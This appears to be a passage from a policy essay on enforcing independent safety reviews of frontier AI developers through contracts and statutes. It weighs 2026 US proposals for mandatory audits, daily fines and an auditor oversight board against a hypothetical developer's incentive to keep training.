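The most reliable way to enforce a private ruling may be to give somebody a legal right that depends on it. Contracts already do this on a small scale. If Tarnwell's customers may suspend payment when the signature is missing, a court will uphold that right, and the judge has to check only whether the signature is there, not whether the model is dangerous.

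Statutes could go further, and American politicians proposed several in 2026. In June two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the penalties would reach $1 million a day. At that rate Tarnwell would pay $90 million over the 90 days of the halt, a tenth of what it saves by carrying on. A daily fine would have to exceed $10 million to change the company's decision by itself. The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, so it might remove some existing protection.

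Other proposals concern who would do the reviewing. In July, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues prefer a board like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This board would set standards for AI auditors, subject to a government's final approval, and could take away their accreditation. They also want to protect auditors who follow accepted practice in good faith from lawsuits. None of this was law by the end of November. Trahan was then reportedly expanding another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to include audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

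Relying on statutes means giving up Premise 3, because a reviewer whose signature the law requires has sovereign backing. Such a reviewer would resemble the courts much more closely than METR does now. The concession is worth making because a statute can also bind every large developer to a minimum set of commitments, which no contract between Tarnwell and its panel could do. No developer could then avoid an awkward promise by declining to make it, and a company that halted its training would have less reason to fear that a competitor would continue.
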